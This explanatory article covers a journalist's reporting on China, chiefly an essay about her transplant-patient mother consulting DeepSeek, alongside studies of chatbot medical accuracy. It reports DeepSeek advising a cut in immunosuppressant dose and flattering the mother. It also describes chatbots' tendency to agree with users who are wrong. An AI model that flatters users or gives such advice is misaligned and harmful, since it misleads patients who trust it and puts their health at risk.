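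More recent reporting suggests the illustrators were right to worry. In 2026, the Chinese business magazine Caixin described an illustrator, Zhu Zijian, who had adopted AI, as Yu planned to. It made him faster, so clients wanted the work sooner and for less money. His income fell, and he eventually lost his job. He said it had become normal for one person to do the work of three.

Xiao Di, an independent game developer, told Zhou in 2023 that illustration was just the beginning and that it "might be programming or customer service next year, or the year after". The worry has since spread beyond illustration. In August 2026, PBS carried a report on Chinese workers who fear that AI will replace them. Consumer spending was weak partly because people were afraid of losing their jobs, according to the report.

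Some workers have won in court. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) described a tech worker in Hangzhou who successfully challenged his employer after AI displaced him. He is 35, which many Chinese tech companies consider too old. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, doubted that such rulings would protect many people, because the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so.

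## What did she find when her mother used DeepSeek as a doctor?

*My mom and Dr. DeepSeek* (Zhou, September 2025), Zhou's first personal essay for Rest of World, follows her mother's conversations over several months with DeepSeek, a chatbot she had come to rely on. Two specialists told Zhou that its medical advice was full of errors. Her mother kept consulting it after hearing this.

### The advice

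Zhou's mother, who lives in a small city in eastern China, had a kidney transplant in 2020. Every few months she makes a two-day trip to Hangzhou for blood tests and about three minutes with a specialist. In February 2025 she started asking DeepSeek about her health between visits. She described symptoms, uploaded lab reports and ultrasound scans, and sometimes chatted for hours.

In March, Zhou's mother reduced her daily dose of immunosuppressant on DeepSeek's advice. Transplant patients take these drugs to stop the immune system from attacking the new organ, so they can lose the kidney if the dose is too low. She also bought green tea extract and lotus root starch on its recommendation. In April she asked how much longer the kidney would last, and the answer of three to five years made her very anxious.

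With her mother's consent, Zhou showed excerpts to two American nephrologists (kidney specialists). Joel Topf of Oakland University said that erythropoietin, a hormone DeepSeek had suggested for her mother's anaemia, could raise the risk of cancer and other complications, though doctors do give it to kidney patients. He was harsher about several treatments meant to improve her kidney function, which he considered unproven, unnecessary, potentially harmful or a "kind of fantasy". He also said he would have been less specific about how long the kidney would last. He tells patients what fraction of people will be on dialysis in two or five years.

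Melanie Hoenig of Harvard Medical School thought the dietary advice was more or less reasonable, but DeepSeek also suggested completely wrong blood tests and confused the original diagnosis with a very rare kidney disease. "It is sort of gibberish, frankly," she said. She said a layperson would find it hard to tell the hallucinations from the legitimate suggestions.

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Because a language model works by prediction, it can name the wrong blood test as fluently as the right one. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers some support for Hoenig's worry about lay readers. Ten lay people and five physicians rated answers to patients' questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude; DeepSeek was not tested. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots, while the lay people rated all of them favourably. However,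 the physicians flagged hallucinations in fewer than 1% of each chatbot's answers.

Chatbots also tend to agree with users, even when the users are wrong. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. Doctors can trigger the same behaviour. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 61 cases 20 times each, with no outside opinion, with an expert's input and with deliberately misleading input. Clinicians' input moved the AI toward both correct and harmful advice.

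DeepSeek flattered Zhou's mother. When she called it her best health adviser, it replied that hearing this made it really happy. But in Zhou's account DeepSeek, not her mother, proposed cutting the dose, so a tendency to agree doesn't obviously explain the essay's most dangerous advice, unless her mother had hinted earlier that she wanted to take less.

The case of Zhou's mother proves that a popular chatbot can give a transplant patient dangerous advice and that she may follow it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Her case is also harder than most, because she is a transplant patient with several complications. Zhou doesn't report what the nephrologists thought of the dose cut, whether her mother's own specialist knew about it, or whether it did any harm. A test in late June found a low white blood cell count, but that has many possible causes, including immunosuppressants. The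 comparison with human care is also incomplete, because nobody reviewed the three-minute appointments for errors.

Detailed accounts like this one are scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews 96 articles on people seeking health information. Most assessed the chatbots' answers or asked users for their impressions, and few observed what people actually did.

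### Why she kept using it

When Zhou passed on the nephrologists' criticisms, her mother said she already knew that DeepSeek had given her contradictory advice. She didn't regard it as an absolute authority, and she had stopped eating the starch. But knowing that a source is unreliable doesn't help much in deciding which of its suggestions to ignore.

Zhou's mother valued time, patience and being treated as an equal. In her specialist's office she felt like a schoolgirl waiting to be scolded, and she was afraid of annoying him with questions. With DeepSeek, she said, "I get to lead the conversation and ask whatever I want." She didn't have to queue or pay to use it. She is also reluctant to bother Zhou, who lives far away.

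Her mother also suspected that the specialist cared more about patient numbers and prescription income than about her. Zhou explains that Chinese public hospitals get only about 10% of their budgets from the government, and that doctors earn bonuses only if their departments turn a profit. Some doctors see more than 100 patients a day. A factory worker in Jiangsu told Zhou that he bought the hay fever medicine DeepSeek suggested instead of the pharmacy owner's choice, because owners "always recommend the most expensive ones".

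But a chatbot that earns no commission can still overtreat patients. The Australian university UNSW (2025) described 384 trials in which simulated patients with asthma or unstable angina consulted Baidu's ERNIE Bot. It made the right diagnosis 77.3% of the time, more often than primary care providers in China. But it also ordered unnecessary lab tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate medication in 57.8%. The researchers saw similar patterns in ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. These results fit Topf's complaint about unnecessary treatments.

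Her preference for the chatbot's manner is easier to defend. In *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities*, an intensive care study, DeepSeek's answers scored higher than clinicians' on clarity, empathy and the satisfaction of patients' families, with no significant difference in accuracy or safety. In *MentalHospital* (2026), which used simulated psychiatric patients, the best models also scored higher than human experts for expressed empathy, but the experts gathered the information they needed more efficiently in interviews.

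Patients often don't know which symptoms are important, and a good doctor takes over the questioning at some point. Zhou's mother enjoyed leading the conversation with DeepSeek, but this meant it worked mostly with whatever she thought to mention.

Zhou's mother used DeepSeek more safely in June, after the white blood cell result. It suggested follow-up tests, and she took the list to a local doctor, who ordered them. Zhou then urged her to see the specialist in Hangzhou. Her mother refused at first because the hospital was so crowded, but eventually agreed.

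Many other people consult chatbots about their health. Zhou cited a 2024 survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which one in six American adults said they did so at least once a month. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), KFF found in 2026 that 32% had done so in the past year. The first figure covers monthly use and the second covers any use in the past year, so they can't be compared to measure how fast the habit is growing.

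### China's AI doctors

Zhou also writes that hundreds of Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek's R1 after its release. They use it to record patients' initial complaints, write up charts and suggest diagnoses. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a mid-2025 review, counted 58 DeepSeek models in 48 of the country's top 100 hospitals. In the studies it covered, DeepSeek's diagnoses matched the known answer between 62.0% and 88.9% of the time, depending on the task.

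Patients can also consult AI doctors without going to a hospital. The payment app Alipay offers about 200, including oncologists, paediatricians and an insomnia specialist that is available at 3 a.m. Tian Jishun, a gynaecologist in Hangzhou, let Alipay use his persona for one of them. He admitted that his AI version had shortcomings and compared it to the first iPhone.

China bans AI doctors from generating prescriptions, but there is little oversight of their other answers to patients, so companies make their own rules. Zhang Chao's startup, Zuoshou Yisheng, runs an AI primary care doctor that about 500,000 people have used. Zhang has barred it from answering questions about children's drug use, and employees scan its responses for questionable advice.

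The ban wouldn't have helped Zhou's mother either, because she already had a prescription and didn't need a new one to take less of the drug.

The obvious remedy is to have a human doctor check the AI's advice, as the Chinese company Synyi AI does in Saudi Arabia. It introduced an AI doctor at a hospital there in April 2025. The AI questions patients through a tablet, orders tests and suggests treatments, and a human doctor reviews its suggestions. The company's chief data officer told Zhou that a doctor who could once work in only one clinic might now run two or three. But a doctor who covers three clinics has less time to check each case, and Zhou's mother turned to DeepSeek because her doctors had too little time for her.

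The researchers Zhou interviewed disagreed about who would benefit from medical AI. Wei Lijia, an economist at Wuhan University, had found that AI assistance can reduce overtreatment and help doctors outside their specialty. His finding concerns doctors who use AI, so it is limited evidence about patients who use a chatbot alone. He thought patients like Zhou's mother might no longer have to travel to big cities. Lu Tang, who studies medical AI ethics at Texas A&M University, warned that models developed in Beijing or Shanghai might not work well for a peasant in a mountain village.

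### From exams to patients

AI companies often cite medical exam results as evidence of their chatbots' ability. Alibaba, for example, announced in May 2025 that its health chatbot had passed China's qualification exams in 12 disciplines. Zhou explains that such scores overstate what a chatbot can do for a patient because exam questions set out the relevant symptoms clearly, while real patients leave things out, use the wrong words and mention irrelevant details.

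Turning that into a clear case is a large part of a doctor's work, but exam questions leave it out by supplying the patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one finally accepted.

Zhou cites two experiments on this. In the first, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Shreya Johri of Harvard and her colleagues built an AI agent that played a patient and described symptoms the way people talk. They used it to test language models in 12 specialties, and all the models did much worse than they had on exams. Johri told Rest of World that the models weren't very good at asking questions and had trouble connecting details scattered across several rounds of conversation.

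The second experiment, from Oxford, used real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) was still a preprint when Zhou wrote about it, and Nature Medicine published it in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess as if they had come up at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

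When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. Zhou had reported that these people did no better than the control group, but in the published results the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

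Bean and colleagues traced the loss to two points in the conversation. Users often gave too little information, and in 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message described the case only partly. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but only about a third of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users were poor at picking out the right ones. The answers were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

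The researchers also repeated the experiment with AI-simulated patients. The models scored better with them than with real people, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. This is a problem for the first experiment Zhou cites, because tests with simulated patients may still make chatbots look better than they are.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

There is no good evidence yet that they have. Newer models are much more capable overall than GPT-4o and the others in the Oxford study, but most of the 2026 tests don't involve the public, so they can't show whether people now describe their symptoms more fully or choose better among the answers.

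Even on written cases, newer ChatGPT models showed no overall improvement in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026), which tested 22 models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer reasoning models had, however, become better at recognising when a patient could stay at home.

According to *CARE-Bench*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blamed the test, which made the chatbot answer with a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions. In their own tests, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma case in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when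 it could answer freely.

Their objection to the 51.6% figure is convincing, though they couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself. But they don't show that the advice is good. The five newer models they tested were right 70.1% of the time when messages were written to sound like a patient's, compared with 63.6% in the exam format.

Models still struggle when they have to draw out the information themselves. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns.

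Language models also struggle with new medical guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical knowledge. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%.

The most encouraging result comes from a clinic study described in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians supervised every conversation, whereas Zhou's mother used DeepSeek without a physician watching. No chat met the researchers' preset criteria for stopping it, but the physicians stepped in to correct or complete up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which covered a single hospital and didn't compare the chatbot with anything else.

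A Chinese trial comes closer to her situation. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 adults. Each read a short medical case, guessed what was wrong and how soon to seek care, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial directly tests whether DeepSeek improves on a person's first guess, at least for common illnesses, but it wouldn't show whether DeepSeek is safe for a transplant patient over months of use.

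### Readers and judges

Longreads recommended the essay on 3 September 2025. The site's editors praised Zhou for tempering the industry's hype, but thought the essay's main strength was its close study of her mother. The Guardian printed it that October, according to a post by Zhou on Bluesky.

Early in 2026, readers argued about the essay on Hacker News, a technology forum. One wrote that "access trumps everything else" and that people would learn to handle wrong answers, as they had with search engines. Another was not too worried about someone as lucid as Zhou's mother. Several said that ChatGPT had listened to them better than their doctors had, and one said it had suggested a blood pressure drug that his doctor then prescribed and that suited him better.

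The dose cut shocked a medical student, who warned that transplant patients should not take such a change lightly. Others blamed flattery, and one called the studies in the essay outdated. These commenters chose to post on a technology forum, and patients who came to harm are less likely to be among them. The man with the new blood pressure drug also had a doctor who could have refused to prescribe it.

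The essay won a 2026 Online Journalism Award for AI reporting in the small newsroom category, according to McGregor (2026) in *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards*. Aspen Digital (2026), a partner in the category, said the category recognised work that describes AI technologies "clearly and accurately". The judges focused more on the storytelling in their comments, which appear in the Online News Association's *My mom and Dr. DeepSeek* entry. They called the essay one of their absolute favourites, admired its "nuance, humanity and complexity", and said that it "went deep and did it in a responsible way".
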